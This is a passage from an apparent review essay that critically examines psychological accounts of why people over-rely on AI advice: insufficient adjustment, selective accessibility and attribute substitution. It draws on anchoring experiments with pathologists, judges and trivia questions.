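In each of the last three rows, the experimenter would record that the person agreed with the AI. Agreement rises when β rises, as Rastogi and colleagues argue, but it also rises when people's own evidence gets weaker for any reason. So the experimenter can't use agreement rates to distinguish overweighting of the advice from selective recall.

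Varying how much time people have doesn't distinguish the three explanations. Extra time could help people move further from the advice, recall more evidence against it or read more about the student. Any of these would increase disagreement with wrong advice, as happened in the experiment with 47 people.

Asking people how sure they are would help only if the experiment also varied the strength of the advice. If the AI's output favoured "fail" by 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, the odds of "pass" would halve for someone whose only problem is one-sided recall, but fall to a quarter for someone with a β of 2. Rastogi and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence as low, medium or high, but described the AI as 85% accurate throughout.

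The model also represents selective accessibility rather crudely. Evidence that favours "pass" by 5 to 1 might combine a good record, which favours "pass" by 10 to 1, with many absences, which favour "fail" by 2 to 1. If seeing the AI's "fail" made only the good record harder to recall, its ratio might drop to 6 to 1, and the total to 3 to 1. The exponent α can't weaken the good record alone, because it strengthens or weakens all the evidence together.

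The equation doesn't represent insufficient adjustment, because it doesn't model steps or time. A β above 1 means the person gave the advice too much weight, which could happen because they stopped adjusting too early or because they barely considered anything else. If β is extremely large, the person always agrees with the AI (wholesale adoption).

### Medicines for aliens

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of time pressure with a logic puzzle. Participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying a list of rules to their symptoms. An AI recommended a medicine and gave a reason. Its recommendation was the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Overreliance was the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that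 people followed. In the timed conditions, one clock counted down 60 seconds for each alien, though people could go over, and another showed the time left in the session.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks of five minutes. Among those who saw the recommendation before answering, overreliance was 56% in timed blocks and 51% in untimed blocks, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). People kept hurrying in untimed blocks that followed timed ones, which probably hid some of the effect.

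Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people either had clocks for the whole 20 minutes or never saw them. This time, among people who saw the recommendation first, those with clocks overrelied significantly more than those without (p = 0.008).

Swaroop and colleagues expected this because they regard AI recommendations as a form of anchoring, and think that people in a hurry stop adjusting earlier. The puzzle suggests another explanation, because it is easy to check that a recommended medicine is correct but takes longer to find out whether there is a better one. Someone in a hurry may check the recommendation, see that it works and move on. This resembles the loop's first test, in which a person keeps the anchor if it seems good enough, but it involves no series of adjustments that time pressure could cut short.

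People who overrelied on the AI in the first half of a session also tended to do so in the second half, and in pilot studies many people said they had either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily. Clocks might therefore raise average reliance by leading a few more people to copy the AI, without changing how far the rest adjust.

When the advice comes after a first answer, hurry may tie people to that answer instead. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, reports that participants under time pressure in an experiment by Cao and colleagues were less likely to move from their initial decisions. If so, hurry keeps people near whatever came first, as insufficient adjustment predicts. But Swaroop and colleagues report that reliance on the AI in the same experiment rose or fell depending on the task and on when the time pressure began.

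*Raising the Stakes* (2025) offers only limited support for insufficient adjustment. People who took longer over a decision were better at resisting wrong advice but also more likely to reject right advice, which is what adjusting away from the AI's answer would produce. However, the study only recorded how long people took, and someone who already doubts the advice is likely to take longer. People also tended to defer more to wrong advice when the stakes were higher. If people weigh the effort of each step of adjustment against its benefit, as the resource-rational argument claims, higher stakes should have made them adjust further.

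*Offloading Score* (2026) assigned time directly, giving 20 people one hour and another 20 four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked, but its purpose was to validate a new measure of reliance. It assumes that time pressure increases reliance and counts a higher score in the one-hour group as a sign that the measure works, so a higher score can't also be evidence for that assumption.

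Rosbach and colleagues cite two older studies of automated aids with opposite results. Under time pressure, people depended more on automation in one study and less in the other.

### Pathologists against a countdown

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues is especially useful because the experts answered on a scale. They had a 10-second countdown for half of the 20 images, both when they estimated alone and when they saw the AI's estimate.

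The countdown shifted weight from the experts' own judgment to the AI's. In the regression, the weight on an expert's earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50, and the weight on the AI's rose from 0.41 to 0.48. For a pathologist who first said 50% and then saw an AI estimate of 80%, this raises the final estimate by about 2 points. The average share of the distance to the AI's estimate that experts covered, ignoring direction, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), from the same group, reports almost identical figures of 0.49 and 0.55, but apparently from the same 560 judgments, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

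Some of this increase may come from the experts' less accurate first estimates of the timed images. Each expert began both rounds with the same set of images and the same time condition, so they had also hurried those first estimates. Working alone, they were off by 15.3 points on average with the countdown and 13.6 without it. A less accurate first estimate predicts the expert's opinion two weeks later less well, so the regression will give it less weight and may give more to the AI's estimate, even if the advice has no more influence than before.

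The variant has a similar problem, because it counts random variation as pull, and hurrying may increase that variation. If two pathologists ignore the AI's estimate of 80% and their own answers drift by chance from 50%, one to 47% and the other to 53%, the variant gives an average pull of 0.09. If hurrying makes them drift to 40% and 60%, the average is 0.27.

The most harmful cases, the 38 switches to the wrong side of the 25% line, were no more common under time pressure. There were 19 in the 280 judgments under the countdown and 19 in the other 280. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the countdown made these errors more severe, because the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points in the 19 timed cases and 19.4 in the others. But with standard deviations of 21 and 17 points and only 19 cases in each set, the 8-point gap could easily be chance, and the researchers did not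 test it statistically.

Other results from the experiment fit the loop better, since the loop implies that people who are surer of their own judgment move further from the advice. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Each step up a four-step scale, from under five years of practice to over 15, was associated with a drop of 0.06 in reliance. Experts who had been more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on it slightly less. But both results could also occur without adjustment, since anyone with good reason to trust their own judgment should give an adviser less weight.

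The experts also followed the AI much more when its estimate was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, giving it a weight of 0.74, compared with 0.30 when it was further away. This would make sense if they adjusted until they reached a plausible value, and is harder to explain if they stopped after a fixed number of steps. But sorting the cases this way exaggerates the difference, because the first group includes many cases in which the expert's first estimate happened to be poor, and a second look would tend to correct those estimates even without an AI.

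### Why ordinary anchors gave a different result

The time limits don't explain the conflict. Rastogi and colleagues gave people 10 to 25 seconds. Röseler and colleagues, who found no effect of time on ordinary anchors, gave people 4 to 22 seconds in one study and 7 seconds in another. The experiments differ more in what people could do with the time than in how long they had.

In the AI experiments, participants had evidence to examine on the screen, such as ten facts, a tissue image or a list of rules, and hurrying left them less time to examine it. When an ordinary anchoring question asks for the length of a river, people rely on what they already know, and another ten seconds adds little to that. The letter study did show people the evidence, but always for 2 seconds, and varied only the time for choosing an answer. A time limit on AI-assisted work can therefore weaken a person's own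 judgment as well as interrupt any adjustment. This seems the most likely explanation for much of the conflict, and it makes the experiments with ordinary anchors the cleaner test of adjustment.

The alien puzzle results don't fit this explanation well. In the experiment with alternating blocks, people without AI advice were about as accurate with the clocks (59%) as without them (58%), although they took 41 seconds per alien instead of 63. Hurrying didn't seem to weaken their judgment on average. But that experiment also found no reliable rise in overreliance, so it doesn't show that hurrying increases the pull of AI advice while leaving unaided judgment unchanged.

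The type of answer also matters. When people choose between "pass" and "fail", a small change in confidence can flip the answer and make the effect of time look large. On a scale, the same change would move the estimate by a few points. But this can't be the whole explanation. The pathologists answered on a scale and still seemed to rely more on the AI under the countdown, while the letter study offered only two answers and time made no reliable difference.

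AI advice is also more informative than a hint that the true value is above or below some number. The students' case came with a claim of 85% accuracy, which may be a good reason to agree, and the pathologists could see which cells the system had detected. Someone with little time to look has even more reason to take such advice. In the redwood study, nothing showed people how good the stranger's answer was, so perhaps they had no reason to trust it more when in a hurry.

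*Anchoring-and-Adjustment During Affect Inferences* is one of the few studies without AI in which time pressure strengthened anchoring. Its 192 participants judged how characters in 21 short scenarios felt. The anchor affected the hurried group, who took 14 seconds on average to complete their ratings, but had no significant effect on the group without a time limit, who took 18. As in the AI experiments, participants had to work out their answers from what was in front of them, so the time limit may have cut short their reading as well as their adjustment.

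## Recalling evidence that fits the advice: selective accessibility

On the selective accessibility account, the system's 80% changes which features of the slide the pathologist has in mind. An estimate based on those features comes out too high, so the slide comes to look like 60% to them. If the pathologist instead adjusts too little, the slide still looks like 50% to them, and 60% is only where they stopped adjusting.

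### Testing whether the anchor could be right

Strack and Mussweiler proposed in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997) that two successive processes produce the usual anchoring result. They developed the idea further in *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (1999).

The first stage takes place while people compare the target with the anchor. Someone asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles considers whether it could be that long and looks for knowledge that fits, rather than reviewing everything they know about the river. For example, they might picture the whole distance from the north of the United States to the south. If the question had mentioned 200 miles, they would only have needed to think of Louisiana. Psychologists call this search for fitting knowledge hypothesis-consistent testing.

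In the second stage, people estimate the length from whatever comes to mind most easily, which includes the facts they have just retrieved. They retrieved facts that fit the anchor, so their estimate leans towards it, even though the anchor has no direct effect at this stage.

Strack and Mussweiler did not expect this to happen every time. Someone who knows the length of the Mississippi will simply report it. An absurd anchor, such as 25,000 miles, requires no search either, because people know that no river is that long.

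The pathologist's case shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that half of what the pathologist could notice on the slide suggests 70% tumour cells and the other half suggests 30%. Without advice, the pathologist notices both kinds equally and says 50%. After the pathologist has considered whether the system's 80% could be right, three quarters of what they notice is the high kind:

estimate = 3/4 × 70 + 1/4 × 30 = 52.5 + 7.5 = 60

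| Share of noticed features that suggest 70% | Estimate | Pull towards 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (no advice) | 50% | 0 |
| 5/8 | 55% | 0.17 |
| 3/4 | 60% | 0.33 |
| All | 70% | 0.67 |

The estimate can never pass 70%, even if the system says 95%, because nothing the pathologist could notice suggests a higher figure. The figure of three quarters is an assumption, because the account predicts that advice of 80% raises the share of high features but not by how much.

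The advice shifts the estimate only if both stages occur. If the pathologist notices a balanced set of features despite the advice, the estimate stays at 50%. It also stays there if the advice brings to mind features that suggest a high estimate, but the pathologist then reviews the whole slide evenly before answering.

### The number alone

Numeric priming is a simpler explanation that involves no search for evidence. The pathologist has just seen the number 80, so it comes to mind again when they need a number, and their estimate moves towards it. If this is right, it shouldn't matter what the number refers to, and an 80 in the slide's catalogue number should have as much influence as the system's estimate. The experiment in which five pages of computations raised people's estimates of cancer incidence seems to show an effect of this kind.

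Strack and Mussweiler tested this idea by changing the question while keeping the number. They asked 32 students whether, for example, the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin was taller or shorter than either 150 metres (the high anchor) or 25 metres (the low anchor). Some then estimated its height and others its width. Estimates after the high anchor were 1.75 standard deviations above those after the low anchor when both questions concerned the same dimension, but only 0.24 above when the dimension changed. Numeric priming predicts an equal gap in both cases, since the numbers were the same.

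The result fits selective accessibility, because facts that make a gate seem tall have little bearing on its width. But it also fits insufficient adjustment, since people have little reason to start from a height when they estimate a width. With only eight students in each group, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

In a second experiment, another 32 students compared the winter temperature in the Antarctic with −20°C or −50°C, or answered a similar question about Aristotle's year of birth. Their estimates of the same quantity then moved towards the anchor (assimilation). Estimates of a very different quantity, such as the temperature in Hawaii, moved away from it (contrast), so a colder anchor for the Antarctic led to a warmer estimate for Hawaii. Strack and Mussweiler propose that people use what they have retrieved as evidence if it seems to represent the thing they are judging,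 and as a standard of comparison if it doesn't. Because the account can explain both assimilation and contrast, it is harder to refute unless researchers can predict which will occur.

### Response times and word recognition

If comparing the target with an anchor retrieves useful knowledge, the comparison should take time but speed up the estimate that follows. Strack and Mussweiler tested this with 67 students, using both believable and absurd anchors. For Gandhi's age at death, for example, the believable anchors were 64 and 79, and the absurd ones were 9 and 140.

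Students took about 7.2 seconds to compare the target with a believable anchor and 6.5 seconds with an absurd one (converted from the paper's reported logarithms). They then took about 4.4 seconds to make their estimates after believable anchors and 6.6 seconds after absurd ones. With believable anchors, students who spent longer on the comparison tended to estimate faster, although the correlation was weak (−0.21).

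Selective accessibility predicts this pattern, but the adjustment loop also predicts quick estimates after believable anchors, because a student who finds 79 plausible has no adjustment steps to take.

Absurd anchors also had a larger effect than selective accessibility can easily explain. The gap between estimates after high and low anchors was 0.42 standard deviations for absurd anchors and 0.17 for believable ones. The difference between these gaps was not quite statistically significant, but the account doesn't explain why absurd anchors would work at all if people can reject them without retrieving relevant facts. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack (2004), in *Anchoring effect*, suggest that people first adjust an absurd value to a more believable one and then test that. A pathologist who thinks 80% is impossible might come down to 65% and start looking for features that fit 65%. On this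 version, selective accessibility depends on an initial adjustment when the advice is far off.

Mussweiler and Strack used a word-recognition test to find out which facts came to mind, since estimates and response times don't show this. In the experiment, described in a chapter by Mussweiler and colleagues, people judged whether the average German car cost more or less than either 40,000 marks (the high anchor) or 20,000 marks (the low anchor). They then decided as quickly as they could whether strings of letters were words. Some of the words were associated with expensive cars, such as "Mercedes" and "BMW", and some with cheaper ones, such as "VW". People recognised the expensive words faster after the high anchor and the cheap ones faster after the low anchor.

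This is the most direct original evidence for the first stage. It shows that the comparison changed what came to mind, but not that people were testing whether the average price could be 40,000 marks. The figure might make people think of a Mercedes simply because a Mercedes costs about that much.

Another of their experiments partly answers this objection. After people compared their own general knowledge with a high standard, they found it easier to think of themselves as knowledgeable, but not easier to think of someone close to them that way. A loose association between high scores and being knowledgeable should have made both easier. So the comparison seems to make people recall facts about the particular thing they are judging.

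Mussweiler and colleagues also point to studies in which anchoring was stronger when people had more information about the target, or were in a sad mood, which tends to make people think more thoroughly. Selective accessibility can explain this, because people who think harder about whether the anchor could be right recall more facts that agree with it. Insufficient adjustment predicts the opposite, that more effort weakens anchoring.

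### Failures to find biased evidence

Two later publications did not find the bias in what people recall. *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory* (Harris, Blower and colleagues, 2019) used an existing test as a "signature test", one whose result should reveal whether selective accessibility is at work. Four experiments with this test found no evidence of selective accessibility, and a fifth, using another method, also found none.

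The replication database FORRT lists this as a failed replication of *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*, the paper in which Mussweiler and Strack published the word-recognition experiment. The paper contained more than one experiment, and the entry doesn't identify which one failed to replicate, so the entry alone is not a reason to discard the word-recognition result.

Harris and colleagues also concluded that some earlier tests of selective accessibility have a shaky theoretical basis, and they advised researchers to stop using them. A test that can succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to selective accessibility provides poor evidence for or against the account. The five experiments therefore remove support from the account without proving it wrong.

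*Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, a 2021 preprint by Štěpán Bahník, separates the two stages better. After comparing a target with an anchor, people gave an example from the target's category, which would mean naming a car if the question was about the average price of a car. Under selective accessibility, a high anchor should lead people to name more expensive cars, but the examples were not biased towards the anchor. However, people who gave examples with higher values also gave higher estimates.

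The first result is evidence against stage one. The equivalent test for pathologists would ask each one to point to one typical area of the slide after seeing the system's 80%. If the advice raises the share of high features from 50% to 75%, about 75% of these pathologists should point to a dense area, compared with 50% of those who saw no advice. A study with about 60 pathologists in each group would usually detect that difference. If the share rose only to 62.5%, the study would need about 250 in each group. A test that collects one example per person may therefore miss a moderate bias.

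The second result is weaker evidence for stage two than it seems. Someone who has always thought of cars as expensive may name an expensive car and also give a high estimate, even if naming the car had no effect on the estimate. To show that the examples affect the estimates, an experimenter would have to change which examples people think of, without changing the anchor, and see whether the estimates change accordingly.

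Röseler and colleagues cite these two publications to support their claim that the selective accessibility model "has been falsified". That claim is too strong for the full model. The preprint found no bias in what came to mind, but its other result is what one would expect if people build their estimates from whatever comes to mind.

### Small cars and New York winters

In an earlier paper, *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, Bahník and Strack (2016) also found conditions under which anchoring disappeared, but the selective accessibility account predicts that it should disappear in those conditions. If an anchor influences people only by bringing facts to mind, it should have no influence when they would have thought of those facts anyway.

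A variation on the pathologist's case shows this. Suppose the system estimates 80% for the whole slide, and the pathologist has to estimate only its densest region. Everything the pathologist could notice there suggests 70%, with or without the advice, because the system's figure can bring dense areas to mind but the pathologist is already looking at one.

Bahník and Strack first tested this with 608 people recruited online. All of them estimated the price of an average new small city car, but some first judged whether an average new car cost more or less than an anchor of either $1,000 or $100,000. Estimates were about $17,200 without an anchor and $21,400 after the high one. The low anchor had no reliable effect, with estimates slightly higher than without an anchor, at $17,900. A low price for new cars in general brings to mind small, cheap cars, which people would think of anyway when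 pricing a small city car.

A second experiment with 614 people asked about temperatures in New York City. Some people first judged whether the average annual temperature was above or below 102°F or −4°F, and then each person estimated the average for either winter or summer. These are the average estimates, after leaving out the highest and lowest fifth in each group:

| First question | Winter estimate | Summer estimate |
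|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5°F | 82.7°F |
| Is the annual average above or below 102°F? | 35.1°F | 81.5°F |
| Is the annual average above or below −4°F? | 30.4°F | 78.4°F |

The high anchor raised only the winter estimates, and the low one lowered only the summer estimates. In a third experiment with 615 people, the same 102°F anchor raised summer estimates by about 3 degrees when the first question was about the summer average, but again had no effect when it was about the annual average. So the high anchor was not too close to people's own summer estimates to move them.

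Insufficient adjustment has difficulty explaining this, because a person who starts at −4°F and stops too early should give a low estimate for winter too. Numeric priming has the same difficulty. But the evidence for selective accessibility is indirect, since Bahník and Strack didn't measure what came to mind. When they controlled for each anchor's distance from the typical answer, the difference between high and low anchors remained for cars and, barely, for summer temperatures, but not for winter temperatures.

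The anchors were also absurd. In the second experiment, 194 of the 196 people asked whether New York's annual average temperature was above or below 102°F said it was below. According to the 1997 paper, people can reject a figure like that without thinking of a single hot day. If so, the comparison should not have brought summer days to mind, and the predicted overlap with the summer question should not have arisen. Either people search for facts that fit an anchor even when it is absurd, or something else made the anchors work in only one direction.

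### Effects that last

People remember facts for longer than they remember having glanced at a number, so if selective accessibility is right, an anchor should keep its effect after people have seen other numbers. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested this with 512 people in Prague. For each of 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower, they generated a random number from 1 to 1,000 on a simulated slot machine and said whether the object's size in metres was smaller or larger than that number. They estimated the sizes only after all 13 comparisons, in the same order, so 12 other questions separated each number from its estimate.

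Going from the lowest to the highest anchor still raised an estimate by 234 metres on average, about 23% of the distance between them. The anchor considered for the previous object made no reliable difference. Numeric priming does not easily explain this result, because later numbers should have displaced the earlier one. Neither does scale distortion, the theory that a number changes how large other values on the same scale seem. Bahník considers the result easily compatible with selective accessibility, but notes that people might have remembered each anchor and adjusted from it afterwards. The experiment shows that an anchor's influence is tied to its object, but does not show how this happens.

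Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025), in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, make the stronger claim that anchors can change people's beliefs without giving them information. They used anchors in this way to study what those beliefs cause. In one experiment, Israeli participants judged whether the likelihood of a recession was above or below an anchor of 10% or 80%, and then estimated it. Those who saw the high anchor gave estimates 16 percentage points higher. In another, participants compared the average household's yearly donations with 120 or 12,000 shekels, and estimates after the high anchor were almost seven times as high.

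Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues then asked the same questions again without anchors, 8.8 days later on average, and 895 people answered. The gap in recession estimates had shrunk to 4.7 points, but donation estimates were still about twice as high in the high-anchor group as in the low-anchor group. The recession anchors had no reliable effect on estimates of household donations or of how well a vaccine works, and the vaccine anchors had none on donations. They conclude that anchoring lasts and is specific to a concept, as selective accessibility predicts.

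Both findings are good evidence against the idea that anchors only distort a scale for a moment, but much weaker evidence for selective accessibility. In the follow-up, the same people answered the same questions, and someone who remembers saying 60% last week may say something similar again. This would also happen if the person had adjusted too little the first time, so a lasting effect doesn't show that biased evidence has stayed in memory. An experimenter could address this by using the follow-up to ask a new question that depends on the same facts, such as how many firms will close in the next quarter.

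The test of specificity is easier to pass than Strack and Mussweiler's, which used the height and width of one building. Height and width are both in metres and easy to confuse, whereas someone who adjusts insufficiently from a recession forecast has no reason to start from it when estimating donations in shekels.

In a further round with 1,030 new participants, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues used 51 anchors for the recession question, from 0% to 100%. The average estimate stayed between about 42% and 63%, and it stopped rising once the anchor passed 90%. Selective accessibility could explain this, because an anchor can bring to mind only facts that people already know, and they may know few signs that a recession is certain. But insufficient adjustment could also explain it, because people who adjust only to the edge of what they find plausible would stop at the same place whether they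 started from 90% or 100%.

None of these experiments measured what came to mind, so they don't test stage one directly. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues also don't mention Harris and colleagues or the preprint on examples, the two publications that looked for the bias and didn't find it. The model's popularity in 2025 is therefore partly based on evidence that doesn't distinguish it from its rivals. The word-recognition test gives stage one some support, but there is also some direct evidence against it. Stage two is plausible but largely untested.

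### From trivia questions to AI advice

Most of these experiments asked about things like rivers and cars, and people had only their memories to search. AI advice usually concerns a case whose details the person can examine, as a judge can examine the evidence in a trial. Mussweiler and colleagues describe an experiment in which experienced judges read a rape case and considered a sentence demanded by a computer science student in the role of prosecutor. Those who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered 12 months. That is an anchoring index of about 0.36, the same as for the wheel of fortune, although the judges had the case material to consult. A sentence doesn't show which facts the judge relied on, so the judges might have looked for facts that fitted the demand or simply adjusted from it.

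AI advice also comes without the higher-or-lower question that starts stage one, so selective accessibility requires people to make the comparison themselves. Mussweiler and Englich (2005), in *Subliminal anchoring*, argue that people do this. In their first experiment, students thought about the average annual temperature in Germany while a computer flashed the number 5 or 20 at them for 15 milliseconds at a time, too briefly to notice. The 35 students analysed estimated 12.8°C on average after the low number and 14.9°C after the high one. In a later experiment in the paper, hidden numbers also made knowledge that fitted them easier to recall.

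These studies are small and the effect is delicate, and Röseler and colleagues report that a different subliminal anchoring effect did not replicate. But AI advice can influence people without hidden numbers. A pathologist who must decide whether to accept an AI estimate of 80% has reason to ask whether it could be right, and the easiest way to check is to look for areas of the slide that fit it.

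The AI system may also do the searching. Many systems display reasons, highlight parts of an image or cite documents along with their recommendations. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the marked cells spared the pathologists from having to find the evidence for the AI's estimate themselves. Such a display can bias what people see even if a number never biases what they recall, so the failure of stage one in memory experiments matters less here. If stage two is right, people will build their estimates from what the display shows them.

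Evidence from the system can also take the pathologist past the 70% limit. Suppose three quarters of what the pathologist has in mind comes from the system and suggests 90%, and the other quarter is a balanced selection of the pathologist's own observations, which average 50%:

estimate = 3/4 × 90 + 1/4 × 50 = 67.5 + 12.5 = 80

The pathologist now gives exactly the system's answer, a pull of 1, but has considered the evidence and never copied the number. An experimenter who saw only the final answer would record that the pathologist had fully adopted the advice.

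This is also harder to call a bias. If the highlights show tumour cells that the pathologist had overlooked, a higher estimate is an improvement. The highlights mislead only if they leave out comparable evidence for a lower estimate, for example by marking tumour cells in the densest areas and ignoring areas with few.

### What would show selective recall or search

Selective accessibility could explain why the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study relied more on the AI's estimates when they were more accurate. A pathologist looking for features that fit an estimate of 80% will find many on a slide where the true share is about 80%, and few on one where it is 30%. But as with the loop, a second look at the slide may explain part of the pattern.

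A direct test would show three groups of pathologists the same slide, with advice such as 80% for one group, 20% for another and none for the third. The advice would have to be a bare number, because highlights on the slide would draw the pathologists' eyes whatever they were thinking. Cameras could record where they looked. If the 80% group spent more time on dense areas than the other groups, the advice would have changed their search, and if that time also predicted their estimates, both stages would have some support. If the groups looked at the same areas for the same time but gave different estimates, selective search could not explain the pull, although selective memory of what they saw still might.

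Asking people to list their reasons would test memory more directly. The list should come before the estimate, because someone who has already answered 60% may invent reasons for it. But writing a list may itself make people think of both sides and weaken the effect of the advice. To check for this, an experimenter could ask only half of each group for a list and compare the two halves' estimates. The comparison would also be useful in practice, since a common remedy for anchoring is to ask people to consider the opposite.

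In a task with separate facts, such as predicting whether a student will pass, researchers could estimate how much each fact influences people's answers. If advice of "fail" makes people give more weight to absences and less to study hours, they are using evidence selectively, which the single exponent in Rastogi and colleagues' model can't represent. If the advice reduces the weight of every fact equally, people are probably just relying more on the advice. Testing which of the ten facts people can recall afterwards would help to show whether the advice changed what came to mind or only how people weighed it.

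The experiments with students, alien medicines and tissue slides recorded people's answers and, in some cases, their confidence or the time they took. They did not measure what people recalled or looked for, so they provide no direct evidence that AI advice makes people recall or seek out information that agrees with it.

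## Answering an easier question: attribute substitution

In both insufficient adjustment and selective accessibility, the pathologist does some thinking about the slide after seeing the system's 80%. In attribute substitution, they may not think about the slide at all. They answer the easier question of what figure the system gave, and mistake that figure for their own estimate of the share of tumour cells.

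### Target and heuristic attributes

Kahneman and Frederick (2012), in *Representativeness Revisited*, a chapter that first appeared in 2002, proposed that people often answer a difficult question by answering an easier one in its place. Kahneman (2018) gives the definition in his Nobel lecture. Someone has to judge one attribute of a thing (the target attribute) and instead assesses a related attribute that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute). This happens under three conditions:

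- The target attribute does not come to mind easily.
- A related attribute does.
- The person's slower, more deliberate thinking, which monitors quick judgments, does not catch the switch.

The classic example is Tom W., a fictitious graduate student whom Kahneman and Tversky described as intelligent but not very creative, with a need for order and a weakness for corny puns. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated how many graduate students each field had. A third group, made up of psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them.

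The description tended to fit smaller fields better (resemblance and size had a correlation of −0.65). The psychology students also read that it was based on personality tests of doubtful validity from Tom's time in high school. Because this evidence was weak, they should have relied mostly on the size of each field. Instead, their rankings matched the resemblance rankings almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97.

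That correlation compares group averages, so it doesn't prove that every student made the switch. But Kahneman points out that the average ranks were widely spread, which would not happen if people in the same group disagreed much.

The students surely knew that resemblance and probability are different, but on Kahneman's account they didn't notice that they were answering a different question from the one they had read. He adds that people who do notice either change their answer or abandon it.

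### The argument for AI advice

Applied to AI advice, the account makes four claims:

1. The case is hard, so the person's own answer does not come to mind easily.
2. The system's answer is in view.
3. The person reports that answer as their own judgment.
4. The person does not notice the switch.

A case is hard in this sense when people struggle to reach an answer, not when they tend to get it wrong. An experienced pathologist may see 50% at a glance and be mistaken, but doesn't need a substitute, so the account should apply better to beginners and unfamiliar cases. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the more experienced pathologists did rely on the AI less, although they also had better reason to trust themselves.

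An answer on a screen is easy to reach, and there is evidence that people can substitute something they have just thought about for the answer to a harder question. Kahneman describes a survey that asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but their correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. Thinking about their love lives apparently gave students an easy answer to the question about their lives as a whole.

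However, the system's 80% is an estimate of the share of tumour cells, the same attribute the pathologist has to judge, whereas satisfaction with one's love life is a different attribute from satisfaction with life. Kahneman writes that "the definition excludes anchoring effects", because an anchor makes a particular value of the target attribute come to mind more easily and does not replace that attribute with another. By his definition, a pathologist drawn to a displayed estimate of 80% is not substituting one attribute for another.

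If the definition of attribute substitution counted the system's 80% as an attribute of the slide, it would include the anchoring effects that Kahneman excludes. A defender of the account could argue for counting it because "What figure did the system give this slide?" is a different and much easier question than "What share of these cells are tumour cells?" But "What number did the wheel stop at?" is also a different question from the one about the United Nations, so every anchor would become a substitute.

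The reply works better when the system's output describes something other than the target. Suppose the system reports 90% confidence that a sample contains enough tumour cells for sequencing, and a hurried pathologist writes down 90% as the share of tumour cells. The pathologist has replaced one attribute with another, perhaps without noticing. A loan officer does something similar if they judge whether an applicant will repay only from a credit score that measures past behaviour, and overlook that the applicant has just lost their job.

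### What else could serve as the easier question

The pathologist could also judge how competent the system seems or how fluent its answer is, instead of whether the 80% is correct. Both are different attributes from correctness, so these substitutions fit Kahneman's definition better than copying the number does.

Someone who substitutes competence would accept the 80% on both a clear slide and a badly stained one, because the system seems equally capable each time. But a system's competence is also evidence about its answers, so relying on it is substitution only if people judge the system instead of considering the particular estimate. In Logg and colleagues' experiment, people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. They may have reasoned sensibly about which source was better, or they may have relied on the label "algorithm" alone.

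Fluency matters mainly when advice comes as text, since a bare 80% has no style. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of why people see human qualities in AI, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that people usually take language as a sign of the beliefs and understanding of whoever produced it. They propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind well-formed text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, and suggest that knowing the text comes from a computer may not prevent it. The review gives a reason to expect people to mistake fluency for correctness, but it doesn't test whether they follow fluent advice more.

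The design of the Tom W. study could test both possibilities. Researchers would collect a set of AI answers in which the most fluent are usually wrong, just as Tom's description fitted the smallest fields. One group would rate how fluent each answer is, another how competent the system seems, and a third how likely each answer is to be correct. If the correctness ratings followed fluency almost perfectly, people would probably be judging fluency instead of correctness.

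### Calculators, experts and random answers

The argument for attribute substitution depends heavily on people not noticing that they have switched questions. Someone who needs 17 × 24 types it into a calculator and writes down 408. A hard question, an available answer and a failure to check it aren't enough for attribute substitution, or everyone who uses a calculator this way would be making the same error as the students who judged Tom W.

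In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define cognitive surrender as accepting an AI system's answer as one's own without critical evaluation. They classify using a calculator as cognitive offloading instead, in which someone deliberately hands over a specific task and keeps reasoning about the rest. This distinction is hard to apply when the system answers the whole question, as it does for the pathologist, because no other part is left to reason about.

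People's response to an obviously wrong answer is a more useful sign. If the calculator displayed 4,080, most people would see that it was too large, since 20 × 20 is only 400. They are still monitoring the answer, even though they aren't calculating it. A pathologist who accepts 80% but would reject it for a slide with hardly any tumour cells is monitoring in the same way.

Knowingly deferring to an expert is not substitution either, because the person deferring has not confused one question with another. Suppose the pathologist asks a colleague who has counted the cells, hears 80% and writes it down. The pull is 1, but the pathologist knows that the figure came from the colleague and has decided that the colleague is more likely to be right.

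Now suppose the pathologist knows the system picks its answers at random. The 80% then has no relation to the slide, so it cannot be the heuristic attribute, which Kahneman's definition requires to be related to the target. Apparent competence cannot be the substitute either, because the pathologist knows the system has none. So if the pathologist's estimate still moves from 50% to 60%, attribute substitution cannot explain the shift. The wheel of fortune had this kind of effect, and insufficient adjustment and selective accessibility both offer explanations for it.

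### When a third of pathologists copy the system

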